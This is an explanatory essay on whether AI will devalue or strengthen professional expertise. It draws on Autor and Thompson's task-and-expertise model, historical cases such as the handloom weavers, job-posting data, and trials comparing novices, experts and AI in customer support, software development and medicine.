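# Will AI devalue professional expertise or strengthen it?

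## What is domain expertise, and what does it mean to lose it?

Domain expertise is specialised knowledge or ability, gained through long training or practice, that a particular kind of work requires. Surgeons, patent lawyers, machinists and air traffic controllers all have it. Until recently, machines could take over only the parts of such work that someone could write down as a procedure. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read scans, draft contracts and write software without anyone spelling out the steps. Economists, historians and educators disagree about how this will affect people who spent years learning to do the same things. Some expect expert knowledge to lose its value, while others expect AI to take over the routine work around it and make the remaining expert work more valuable.

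### Why expertise pays

Crossing guards and air traffic controllers do broadly the same job, making quick, life-or-death decisions to keep people and vehicles from colliding. Yet the median American controller earned $132,250 in 2022 and the median crossing guard $33,380, according to the labour economist David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024). A lecture he prepared with his MIT colleague Neil Thompson, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024), opens with the same comparison, using newer figures of $137,380 and $36,370.

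Training, rather than the stakes of the work, explains the pay gap between air traffic controllers and crossing guards. A controller needs years of education and on-the-job apprenticeship, while most US states require no formal training for a crossing guard. Most controllers could fill in for crossing guards, but not the reverse. Autor argues that expertise earns a premium when it is both necessary for the task and relatively scarce. Some work meets only one of these conditions. Few people can shoe a horse or set type by hand, but hardly anyone needs them to. Childcare is necessary, but it pays badly because employers ask for little training or certification. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) treat the wage premium and the barrier to entry as effects of the same cause, and use this to build a theory of how pay changes when a machine takes over part of a job.

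Technology has changed which expertise is scarce and necessary, and Autor divides this history into three periods. Before the Industrial Revolution, expertise was artisanal. A blacksmith or clockmaker followed practised procedures and judged how to adapt them, so no part of one handmade musket would fit another. Mass production broke this work into simple steps and destroyed most of the market value of artisanal expertise. As factories and offices grew more complex, they needed "mass expertise" from machinists, typists, bookkeepers and telephone operators, who had to read, calculate and follow exacting rules with little room for judgement. Computers then followed rules more cheaply than clerks did, and gave doctors, lawyers and managers cheap information for their decisions. In this third period, of elite expertise, the pay of people with graduate degrees rose steeply, while many displaced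 clerical and production workers moved into low-paid service jobs.

### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Professional judgement was hard to computerise because programmers had to specify every step and exception in advance, and nobody could write down all the steps of judgement. It relies on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognise a friend in a baby photograph. Economists call this problem Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

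People become experts by practising, usually alongside someone who already has the skill. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) distinguishes codifiable knowledge, which can be stored in a manual or database, from tacit knowledge, which novices gain by working with more experienced people, partly in exchange for their labour. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, give the example of a new nurse who works through a checklist of vital signs and medication times, while an experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register anything. Their account draws on the Dreyfus model, in which learners move from explicit rules towards intuition. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that this model underrates analysis and search in expert thinking, but he is disputing what years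 of practice produce, and hardly questions whether novices need them.

Modern AI systems learn from examples too. Their developers supply many cases rather than a rule, and training adjusts the system until its outputs fit them. This lets the system pick up regularities that no one has ever stated. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that an older diagnostic program built around ten variables could never discover that an eleventh mattered, whereas a modern system can. They judge that AI has "arguably overcome" Polanyi's paradox, but find it ironic that the machine usually cannot explain to people what it has learned.

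That last limit may already be weakening. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-4o a set of maths-tutoring conversations in which novice and expert tutors had responded to the same pupils' mistakes, and asked it to write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. People with no experience of tutoring maths then wrote their own replies to pupils after reading the model's steps, steps that expert tutors had described in interviews, or no guidance. Those who read the model's steps came closer to the experts' scores than those who read the experts' own account. The test is narrow (a single reply to a primary-school pupil's error), and GPT-4o also did scoring for the study, with eight human tutors rating a sample of 40 conversations as a check. Still, it directly demonstrates Polanyi's point,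 because the tutors' replies contained knowledge that the tutors could not fully describe.

The sociologist Harry Collins has long doubted that machines can acquire all such knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports a recent version of the argument, by Collins and Thorne, that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly from talk inside small, closed groups, which language models cannot currently access. This objection is more about what information the systems can access than about how they learn. The old barrier to machines learning such knowledge no longer holds where expert behaviour leaves a record.

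### Tools, pay and authority

Automation means a machine does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means a machine makes a person more productive at work they still do. The same invention can do both, depending on who uses it. London cab drivers train for years to memorise the city's streets, and satellite navigation on a phone has made that knowledge unnecessary. Air traffic controllers also use satellite positioning, radar and two-way radio. Autor writes that without such tools they could do little more than squint at the sky.

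Pay is also only one part of professional standing, which includes control over entry and the authority to make decisions, and these can change separately. American physicians, for example, were once the only people allowed to diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. In the early 1960s a group of nurses and doctors, worried by a growing shortage of primary care physicians, created a new occupation, the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who may interpret tests, diagnose and prescribe. The American Medical Association, the physicians' main lobbying body, fought hard against the change in regulations. By 2022 about 224,000 nurse practitioners were working, nearly three times as many as in 2011, and their median salary was $125,900. Physicians therefore now share their authority to diagnose and prescribe. But entry to their own profession is no easier, because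 they still need a medical licence that nurse practitioners do not have. Earnings in medicine also rose steeply during the decades of computerisation.

### Deskilled jobs, lost skills and skills never learned

Writers use "deskilling" to mean different things, which makes the evidence easy to misread. Job deskilling lowers the skill a job requires, whatever happens to the people who do it. Crowston and Bolici use the word in this sense in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*. They conclude from earlier research that computers often simplify some work while making other work more demanding.

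Skill loss is the decline of an ability that a person already had, usually from lack of practice. Crowston and Bolici cite a company whose accountants relied so heavily on automated software that they could no longer carry out one accounting process without it. When the firm later switched to a less automated package, disruption followed. Medical authors often call this kind of loss "deskilling" as well. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, define the term as regression through disuse, citing research on colonoscopy. They use "never-skilling" for never gaining an ability because AI did the work that would have taught it, and "mis-skilling" for when a trainee acquires a flawed ability that passes for real competence.

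A clerk whose job has become simpler may still remember how to do the old work. A trainee who never learned to read a scan has no skill to lose, so a study that measures decline will miss that trainee.

The best-known theory of job deskilling is Harry Braverman's, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, a Marxist writer, argued that managers keep the planning of work for themselves and leave workers to carry out simplified tasks. He extended the argument from assembly lines to offices. *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis* summarises the thesis as a general trend in the twentieth century towards lower skill and less worker control. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) warns that many readers have reduced the book to a claim that capitalism pushes workers steadily towards simpler labour, a view Braverman himself thought too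 simple.

The main historical objection is that new technology also created new skilled work. There were no electricians before electricity came into use, and no aircraft crews before aircraft. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. Such work tends to pay more than existing work, and MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* attributes this premium to the scarcity of the expertise that new work requires.

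Braverman's defenders reply by asking who got the new jobs. VoxEU's *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers* reports worldwide deskilling among these workers over more than six decades. It also quotes Autor's finding that almost all occupational change among Americans without a college degree between 1970 and 2016 was from the middle of the job ladder towards the bottom. The two sides are largely counting different people. An economy can gain skilled occupations while the workers who lost their old skilled jobs never enter them.

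### The handloom weavers

The British handloom weavers are the usual historical case. In 1768 a weaver near Manchester earned about as much as a building labourer. Spinning machines then filled the market with cheap yarn, which increased the demand for weavers. From the late 1790s, weavers earned more than labourers for roughly twenty years. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, calls this difference a rent on a skill that had become scarce.

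High wages made even a poor power loom worth building. William Horrocks's 1803 design drove the shuttle across the cloth at an effective rate of about 35 passes a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could just cover its costs because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, employed women at lower wages and had a new machine for preparing the thread. By 1836 power looms had reached about 100 passes a minute.

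Hand weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. But the number of hand weavers kept rising, to about 240,000, because they had little other work available. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820. Hundreds of thousands of weavers still worked at handlooms in the early 1830s.

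These numbers are imperfect evidence that machines destroy expertise. Hand weavers' pay had already more than halved by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,150 power looms, so competition among the weavers themselves probably caused some of the fall. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one place, but elsewhere say that the trade was easy to enter and generally needed no great skill. The weavers' wage premium came mostly from a surge in demand, and it is a weak guide to professions whose members train for a decade. Power looms also didn't always make weaving less skilled. Okazaki found that in early twentieth-century Japanese silk weaving, the machines took over routine tasks and left weavers to concentrate on the non-routine ones.

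### Two scenarios for AI

In one scenario, AI strengthens expertise. It takes over routine work and advises on the rest, so experts can handle more cases and harder ones. People with solid but less elite training begin to do work now reserved for specialists, much as nurse practitioners took on work once reserved for doctors. Experts remain in charge because someone has to direct the systems, check their output and answer for the result. Autor compares AI to an online video about replacing a fuse box, which is useful to someone who already knows how to handle high voltage and dangerous to anyone else. This scenario assumes that good work with AI still requires trained people, so it depends on a continuing supply of them.

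In the other scenario, AI devalues expertise. Knowledge that took years to acquire becomes available to anyone at low cost, so its price falls, fewer people train for it, and decision-makers consult the machine before the specialist. Institutions, meaning the lasting roles, rules and shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, then struggle to adapt because the experts who used to revise them have lost either the skill or the standing to do so. This scenario depends on AI matching or surpassing experts across the whole of their work, including judgement, and doing it cheaply enough that human expertise is no longer scarce or no longer necessary. This happened in chess, where teams of a human and a machine briefly beat either one alone, until the machines improved so much that the human partner had nothing to add.

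## When AI takes over part of a job, does the remaining expertise gain or lose value?

In 1980, American inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks, $14.30 an hour against $13.07 after adjusting for inflation. Both jobs involved a lot of rule-based work. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and worked out prices. Computers then took over much of this work. By 2018, accounting clerks' pay had risen 39% to $18.17 an hour, and their number had fallen 32%, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay had fallen 13% to $12.43, while their number had risen 175%, from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

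Under most economic accounts of automation, accounting clerks and inventory clerks should have fared similarly. In the standard task model, a machine that takes over a task reduces demand for the people who did it, though higher productivity may offset some of the loss. Studies of "exposure" to automation often simplify this further by counting the share of a job's tasks that a machine could do and treating a high share as a threat. Autor and Thompson agree that the number of automated tasks matters, but argue that the type of task matters too. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that need training to solve. It took over tracking and pricing from inventory clerks and left them with counting, stocking and weighing goods.

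### Who can do the work that remains

In Autor and Thompson's model, a job is a bundle of tasks of varying difficulty, and each worker has to do all the tasks in it that a machine doesn't. Some tasks are bundled because they are hard to hand to someone else. Professionals mostly file their own travel receipts, for example, because only the traveller knows what the spending was for. The model also treats expertise as a single scale, on which anyone who can do a hard task can do all the easier ones. Experts can therefore compete for novices' jobs, but not the other way round.

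Once a machine can do a task, workers no longer need the skill for it, and this can change who qualifies for the job. If the task was one of the hardest in the job, more people qualify, so employment rises and competition pushes pay down, even though each worker produces more. If the task was one of the easiest, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people are suited to it, and they earn more. The same task can be among the hardest in one occupation and among the easiest in another. Proofreading is an easy part of a professor's job but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so the same software can raise pay for professors and lower it for editorial assistants.

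A change in the number of tasks alters how much work an occupation has, so it moves pay and employment in the same direction, whereas a change in expertise moves them in opposite directions, as happened with the clerks.

The formal version places tasks and workers on a scale from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise *e* can do any task up to *e*, and machines can do any task up to *I*. If an occupation's hardest task is at *φ*, a worker can enter when either *e* or *I* is at least *φ*. As *I* approaches *φ*, machines do more of the job cheaply, each worker produces more, and pay rises. When *I* reaches *φ*, machines do all the expert tasks. Workers are left with generic work that any adult can do, such as greeting customers, and their pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work.

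### A worked example

Suppose an insurer employs claims assessors who do three tasks, each taking a third of the day. They log claims (difficulty 30 out of 100), price repairs (60) and judge whether the policy covers the damage (90). The local workforce has 1,000 people, whose expertise is spread evenly across the same scale. People qualify if their expertise is at least 60, the average difficulty of the tasks, so 400 people qualify. One in ten of them takes the job, at $30 an hour.

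The effect on pay follows from a formula in Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, who apply the model to current AI systems:

pay = *k* × *A*^(1 − 1/*σ*) × *L*^(−1/*σ*)

Here *A* is output per worker, *L* is the number employed, *k* is a constant, and *σ* measures how strongly sales respond to price. In this example, *σ* is 1.5, so a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%. Automating any one of the three tasks lets each assessor handle 50% more claims.

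| | Before | Machine takes the easiest task | Machine takes the hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of remaining tasks | 60 | 75 | 45 |
| People who qualify | 400 | 250 | 550 |
| People employed | 40 | 25 | 55 |
| Hourly pay | $30 | $47 | $28 |
| Price of an assessment (before = 100) | 100 | 104 | 62 |

The machine takes one of three tasks in both cases, so counting tasks can't distinguish them. If 400 people still qualified, pay would rise to about $34 either way. The gap between $47 and $28 comes entirely from the change in who can do the job.

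Taking away easy work disqualifies some people because, in this example, people qualify on their average ability across tasks. An assessor who logs claims superbly can make up for shaky judgement about policies until a machine does the logging. Under a stricter rule that requires people to be able to do the hardest remaining task, only 100 would qualify at the start. Removing the easiest task would leave all 100 qualified, and their pay would rise from $30 to $34 because each would produce more. Removing the hardest task would let in 300 more people and cut pay to about $14.

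Autor and Thompson use the strict rule in their theory and the average in their data, a switch they acknowledge in a footnote. The difference matters for employment because, under the strict rule, an occupation that loses its easy tasks shrinks only relative to others that have become easier to enter. Hosseini and Lichtinger treat the two rules as ends of a range and argue that real jobs lie between them, since people can often offset weakness in one task with strength in another.

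### Four decades of American jobs

To test the model, Autor and Thompson used vocabulary to estimate how much expertise thousands of tasks require. Specialists coin short words for things they often discuss, so a rare word that appears mostly in one field is a sign of specialised knowledge. "Elasticity" is one such word. "Pernicious" is also uncommon, but it appears in law, medicine and journalism, so it is weaker evidence of expertise. A task's score is the average for the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

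They then compared two US government catalogues of job descriptions, from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks by meaning. File clerks, for example, no longer operated a keypunch but now entered file data into a computer. They used these differences to measure how expertise had changed in each of 303 occupations, and compared the results with pay and employment from 1980 to 2018.

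The results go in the direction the model implies. When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew by about 1.8% more than otherwise and its employment by about 5% less. A 10% increase in the number of tasks went with about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment, as older models would suggest. Taken alone, the change in expertise accounts for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations and about 2% of the differences in employment growth. The general tendency is therefore weak, and the two kinds of clerk are unusually clear examples of it.

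The data also track occupations rather than individual workers. Accounting clerks' average pay rose 39%, but this could be partly because less skilled clerks left, and those who stayed may not have seen a comparable rise. Autor and Thompson find signs that both the mix of workers and the pay for the same kind of worker changed, but they can't confidently separate the two effects. Only higher pay for the same kind of worker would mean that a given person's expertise had gained value.

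In lecture slides from March 2026, Autor and Thompson add two more cases. By 2018 there were 60% fewer proofreaders than in 1980, and their pay had risen 44%, compared with 20% in other occupations. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew to 1.4 times its 1980 level by 2000 and about 3.5 times by 2018, while their pay slipped relative to other workers'. Satellite navigation had devalued their knowledge of the streets, but it probably explains only part of the growth, because ride-hailing companies arrived in the same years and got around limits on taxi licences in many cities.

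A stronger test uses routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and made up about two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared after 1977. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks had similar pay in 1980, but losing routine work would raise accounting clerks' expertise score by about two standard deviations and lower payroll clerks' by about as much. Across all occupations, pay later rose where the calculation implied a gain in expertise and fell, relative to other jobs, where it implied a loss. This is better evidence of cause and effect because the calculation uses only what the jobs looked like before most of the computers arrived.

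For employment, the same test shows the expected effect only when it excludes four occupations that nearly vanished: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and lathe operators. With them included, the effect is indistinguishable from zero.

Measuring expertise by vocabulary produces some strange results. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. In 1980, construction workers and mechanics as a group scored 0.69 standard deviations above the average worker, while professionals scored only 0.09 above. Managers' descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency", and within that group higher scores go with slightly lower pay. The word "mop" counted as specialised until Autor and Thompson corrected the scores with a list of words that ten-year-olds know. They suspect that such errors matter less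 when comparing an occupation with its own past. That is reasonable, since vague descriptions tend to stay vague, but the measure still looks least reliable for the professions.

The expertise scores measure something beyond schooling. Among occupations in the same broad group with similarly educated workers, those scoring one standard deviation higher on expertise paid about 7% more in 1980 and 13% more in 2018.

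### Evidence since ChatGPT

These data end four years before ChatGPT's release, and Autor and Thompson write that their paper "predicts the past". Generative AI can also do work that no one can write down as rules, so it may remove expert tasks more often than earlier computers did.

In the closest test so far, Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after ChatGPT appeared. Postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*. Advertised pay rose where AI took the less skilled tasks but, according to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, did not rise where it took the more skilled ones. This supports the claim that losing easy work raises pay, but only weakly supports the claim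 that losing hard work lowers it.

The consulting firm PwC applied a similar method to more than a billion job advertisements. It labels jobs "professionalised" if AI raises the expertise they need and "democratised" if AI lowers it. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) classes about half of advertised jobs as democratised and about a quarter as professionalised. Professionalised jobs have had 42% higher wage growth, as the model predicts. But they are growing twice as fast, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *2026 AI Global Jobs Barometer* (2026), and the model predicts that they should grow more slowly. Job advertisements measure openings, and employers who can't find qualified people may advertise more. Demand for expert work may also be growing fast enough to outweigh the smaller pool of workers, in which case the model's prediction about employment is a poor guide to the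 present.

Hosseini and Lichtinger try to project how AI will affect pay. They had a language model rate how much training a worker needs for each of 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, first without an AI assistant and then with one. They also estimated which tasks AI could take over completely and how much time it could save on the others. These estimates let them compare how much AI raises workers' pay by making them more productive with how much it lowers their pay by qualifying more people to compete with them.

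The extra competition is greatest in fairly expert occupations below the very top. In the most expert ones, so few people are close to qualifying that even much lower requirements let in hardly anyone, and pay rises sharply with productivity. Overall, productivity has a larger effect than competition in the calculations, and pay gaps between occupations widen. When the calculations include only the lower barriers and allow for the time people need to retrain, pay inequality between occupations eventually falls by about 9%, with four-fifths of that change happening within nine years.

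These projections rely on a language model's estimates of how much easier AI makes each task, and those estimates are hard to check. The projections also leave out the possibility that firms replace workers with AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that including it could make inequality much higher or somewhat lower, depending on assumptions that nobody can yet establish.

### Programmers and doctors

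Programming shows how AI can raise the value of expertise for some members of an occupation and lower it for others. Senior engineers regard boilerplate code, looking up syntax and routine debugging as chores. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson expect them to become more productive and better paid as AI does this work and leaves them with design and harder problems. Junior engineers' main skill is writing working code, so automating it should lower entry-level pay and may bring in people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill.

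So far, junior jobs have not generally become easier to enter. Several studies cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger find that hiring of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. One explanation is that the bundles of tasks that make up jobs are changing. The model assumes that a junior job keeps its remaining tasks and gets easier to enter, but a senior engineer with an AI system may absorb those tasks, leaving no easier job for newcomers to enter.

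Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, raises a related problem with experiments in which AI helps novices most: they give juniors and seniors the same task. At work, a first-year lawyer drafts memos while a partner manages clients and plans strategy, and AI does the drafting more easily. Novices in these experiments therefore improve at a task that employers may no longer need them to do.

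Diagnosis is one of a physician's expert tasks. Autor and Thompson expect that if AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' pay may fall, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants could take on more of the work and earn more. Rural areas that struggle to attract specialists could get better care from nurses working with AI.

Nurse practitioners are the main precedent for this kind of sharing of expert work. Autor credits electronic records with part of the profession's growth, because they gave nurse practitioners fuller information about patients and made it easier to consult colleagues. But the main cause was changes in training and regulations, and no machine had made diagnosis easy enough for nurses to take over. So the rise of nurse practitioners is only weak evidence that AI will spread expert work further.

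The model also leaves out licensing. It assumes that anyone able to do the work can enter the job, but medicine and law also require permission. Even if AI made diagnosis easy, licensing rules would still keep most people out. In the invented insurance job, if AI took over the hardest task, pay would rise to $34 for a fixed pool of 400 licensed assessors but fall to $28 with open entry. A licensed profession may therefore gain from automation that would otherwise reduce its pay, for as long as it can keep its rules. Autor and Thompson expect medical bodies to try to keep theirs.

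### Letting more people do expert work

Removing expert tasks hurts the people who already do them, but it may benefit many others. Autor used this idea in 2024 to argue that AI could help rebuild the middle class. Earlier computers mainly helped elite experts, by giving them easy access to information. AI can help with the decisions themselves, so a nurse, paralegal or technician with sound basic training could take on some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and engineers.

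The potential benefits are better jobs for people without elite degrees and cheaper services for everyone. Autor cites an estimate that over four decades US healthcare prices rose about 200%, and education prices about 600%, relative to household incomes, partly because of the cost of employing experts. He also cites early trials in which AI assistance helped less skilled workers most. He argues that societies could achieve these benefits if they choose to, but says explicitly that this is not a forecast.

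The obvious objection to wider entry is that it lowers the pay of people already in the job, as it does in Autor's own model. Autor accepts this and sees it as part of the benefit, since he wants AI to weaken doctors' monopoly over medical care and lawyers' monopoly over legal documents. In the insurance example, when AI takes the hardest task, the 40 existing assessors each lose about $2 an hour, and the 15 newcomers each gain about $8 if they earned $20 elsewhere. The newcomers gain $120 an hour in total, the existing assessors lose roughly $80, and customers pay 38% less for an assessment. When AI takes the easiest task instead, the assessors who still qualify do very well, 15 people lose their jobs, and customers pay slightly more.

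So lower pay gives experts a reason to oppose Autor's proposal, but it is not a good argument against the proposal as a whole. A more serious problem is that newcomers gain only if the work still requires some skill. A trained nurse can do more valuable work if AI reduces the expertise it requires, but if AI reduces it so far that untrained people can do the work too, the nurse's pay falls along with the doctor's. Autor calls a future in which people supply only undifferentiated labour a "hellscape". He expects AI to stop short of that because he thinks high-stakes work will still need trained people, but this depends on what AI can do, and the economics does not guarantee it.

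### When demand stops growing, or no tasks remain

The model assumes that when a service gets cheaper, people buy enough more of it to raise total spending. If they don't, higher productivity can lower workers' pay. Suppose a 1% cut in the price of an insurance assessment raised sales by only 0.5%. If the number of assessors stayed the same, automating any one task would lower their pay from $30 to $20, because they would produce far more assessments than customers would buy at the old price.

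Autor thinks demand for healthcare, education and software is almost limitless. He contrasts these with farming, which employed about 35% of American workers in 1900 and about 1% in 2022, because people did not eat much more as food got cheaper. Accounting clerks may be closer to farmers than to doctors, since a firm needs only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson concede that limited demand could explain the fall in clerks' numbers equally well. It doesn't easily explain the rise in their pay, unless firms kept their best clerks and let the others go. These explanations are hard to tell apart without data that follow individual clerks.

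Automation can also lower the expertise a job requires and later raise it. Amazon's inventory systems first took over much of the thinking in warehouse work, which made it easier to enter. The company now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots. Autor and Thompson point out that the remaining jobs may be more technical, better paid and scarcer. People who keep or get those jobs would gain, but most of the people displaced would have to find work elsewhere.

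The model's most important assumption for advanced AI is that every occupation includes some generic work that no machine can ever take over. The four occupations that spoiled the employment test show what happens when this assumption fails. Automation and foreign competition took nearly all the work of telephone operators and textile machine operators. Their jobs mostly disappeared, whereas in the model they would have become easier to enter and filled up with less skilled workers.

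Autor and Thompson describe two long-run scenarios, one in which AI does everything people can do and another in which people do new kinds of expert work that nobody can yet imagine. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will still work in jobs much like today's, and less sure about 2040 and 2050. Experts' pay may give little warning of which scenario is coming. In the formal model, an occupation's pay keeps rising as machines take over its easier tasks, and it loses its premium only when they take over the last expert task. A profession with record pay could therefore be safe for decades or close to losing that premium.

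## Does good work with AI still need an expert?

Experiments can test Autor's expectation that high-stakes work will still need trained people. In medicine, for example, a study could give the same cases to a doctor working alone, an AI system working alone, a doctor using the system, and someone with much less training using it, then compare the results.

Most trials compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. A hospital needs that comparison before it buys software, but it reveals little about the value of expertise, because AI can help doctors and still do better without them. Comparing a doctor who uses AI with AI alone shows whether the doctor adds anything. Comparing that doctor with a novice who also uses AI shows whether the doctor's training adds anything. If the novice does equally well, the training is no longer necessary for that task, and on Autor's account the pay premium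 for it should disappear. The popular comparison between a doctor alone and AI alone is less informative than it looks, because the weaker of the two may still catch the other's mistakes.

Hardly any study includes all four arrangements, so the answer has to come from several fields.

### Novices with a good assistant

In the best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for small American businesses. In late 2020 and early 2021 the company gave many of them a tool, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could ignore the suggestions and followed only 38% of them. The company trained a few people from each team at a time, so the economists could compare agents who had the tool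 with colleagues still waiting for it.

Customer-support agents with the AI tool resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not get significantly faster and saw small drops in resolution rates and customer satisfaction. With the tool, agents two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The tool's developers trained it with extra weight on top performers' conversations, so it probably passed their methods on to other agents and offered the top performers little that was new.

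The tool sometimes crashed for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they first got it. The benefit was small when an outage came one month after they started and larger after three months, and it appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. It looks like the agents learned from the tool, but outages were rare, the chats during them may have been of a different kind, and the data on individual chats record only how long each one lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

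GPT-3 is many generations old, so the 15% is a historical figure. The weak result for top agents has held up better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how often they solved the problem, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents.

*Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Campero and colleagues asked 200 programmers to reproduce a web page. Half had help from GPT-3, and they finished about 30% faster than the rest. The researchers then gave the tool to 50 people who could not program, and 95% of them finished in about the same time as the professionals.

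A copy of a web page is unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether it matches the original. Checking is harder in medical billing, where coders turn patient records into standard codes. When 80 coders got an AI system that proposed codes, the experienced ones gained more than the newcomers because they could judge the proposals faster. Crowston and Bolici use such cases to separate three things a person may have to do with an AI system: ask it for the right thing, evaluate the output, and edit it. Novices catch up when these steps are easy, but experienced workers keep their advantage if any step needs training, even if AI does most of the work.

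### Experienced software developers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with people at the opposite end of the skill range. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When allowed AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

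The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, although the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers had predicted a cut of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest several causes for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they kept. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had unwritten conventions that the developers knew and the AI did not. So AI slowed these developers partly because they were already so good at the work, and Becker and colleagues warned that it might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

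METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with a small slowdown. METR (2026) calls these data unreliable, and they probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest users didn't take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

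In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial describes doing much the same, keeping important or daunting tasks out of the study in case the coin flip ruled out AI. The original 19% may therefore have been too pessimistic even for early 2025. A reanalysis of the later data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall saving at about 6%, ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer.

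The slowdown no longer describes programming in late 2026, because it was measured with tools that developers have stopped using. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is a more lasting finding. They were experts working on their own projects, yet their estimates were wrong by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask professionals how much AI helps them.

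The METR trials show whether a tool speeds up an expert, but they mostly leave open the value of expertise because they include no beginners using the same tool on the same code. The original paper also mentions early experiments with AI working alone. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but tended to leave out documentation and tests, so a maintainer would still have had work to do.

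### Doctors, patients and lawyers

Medicine has the best trials, and several of them include AI working alone. In the most cited one, from late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, graders scored each physician's reasoning, including the arguments for and against each diagnosis and the choice of next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

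The same group's next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, asked 92 physicians how they would manage a patient, a question that often has no single right answer. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Again, physicians with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone.

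Those physicians may have used the model poorly, a possibility that the trial in *From Tool to Teammate* was designed to address. Seventy clinicians used a customised version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, then the AI summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians using conventional resources averaged 75%. With the AI, they averaged 82% when they gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to distinguish this from the scores of clinicians working with it. Better design evidently helps doctors get more out of the AI, but adding a doctor did not measurably improve on the AI alone.

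*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises this literature and reports that more recent reviews reach the same conclusion. On average, clinicians with AI do better than clinicians without it on several measures of diagnosis, but they don't necessarily do better than the AI alone.

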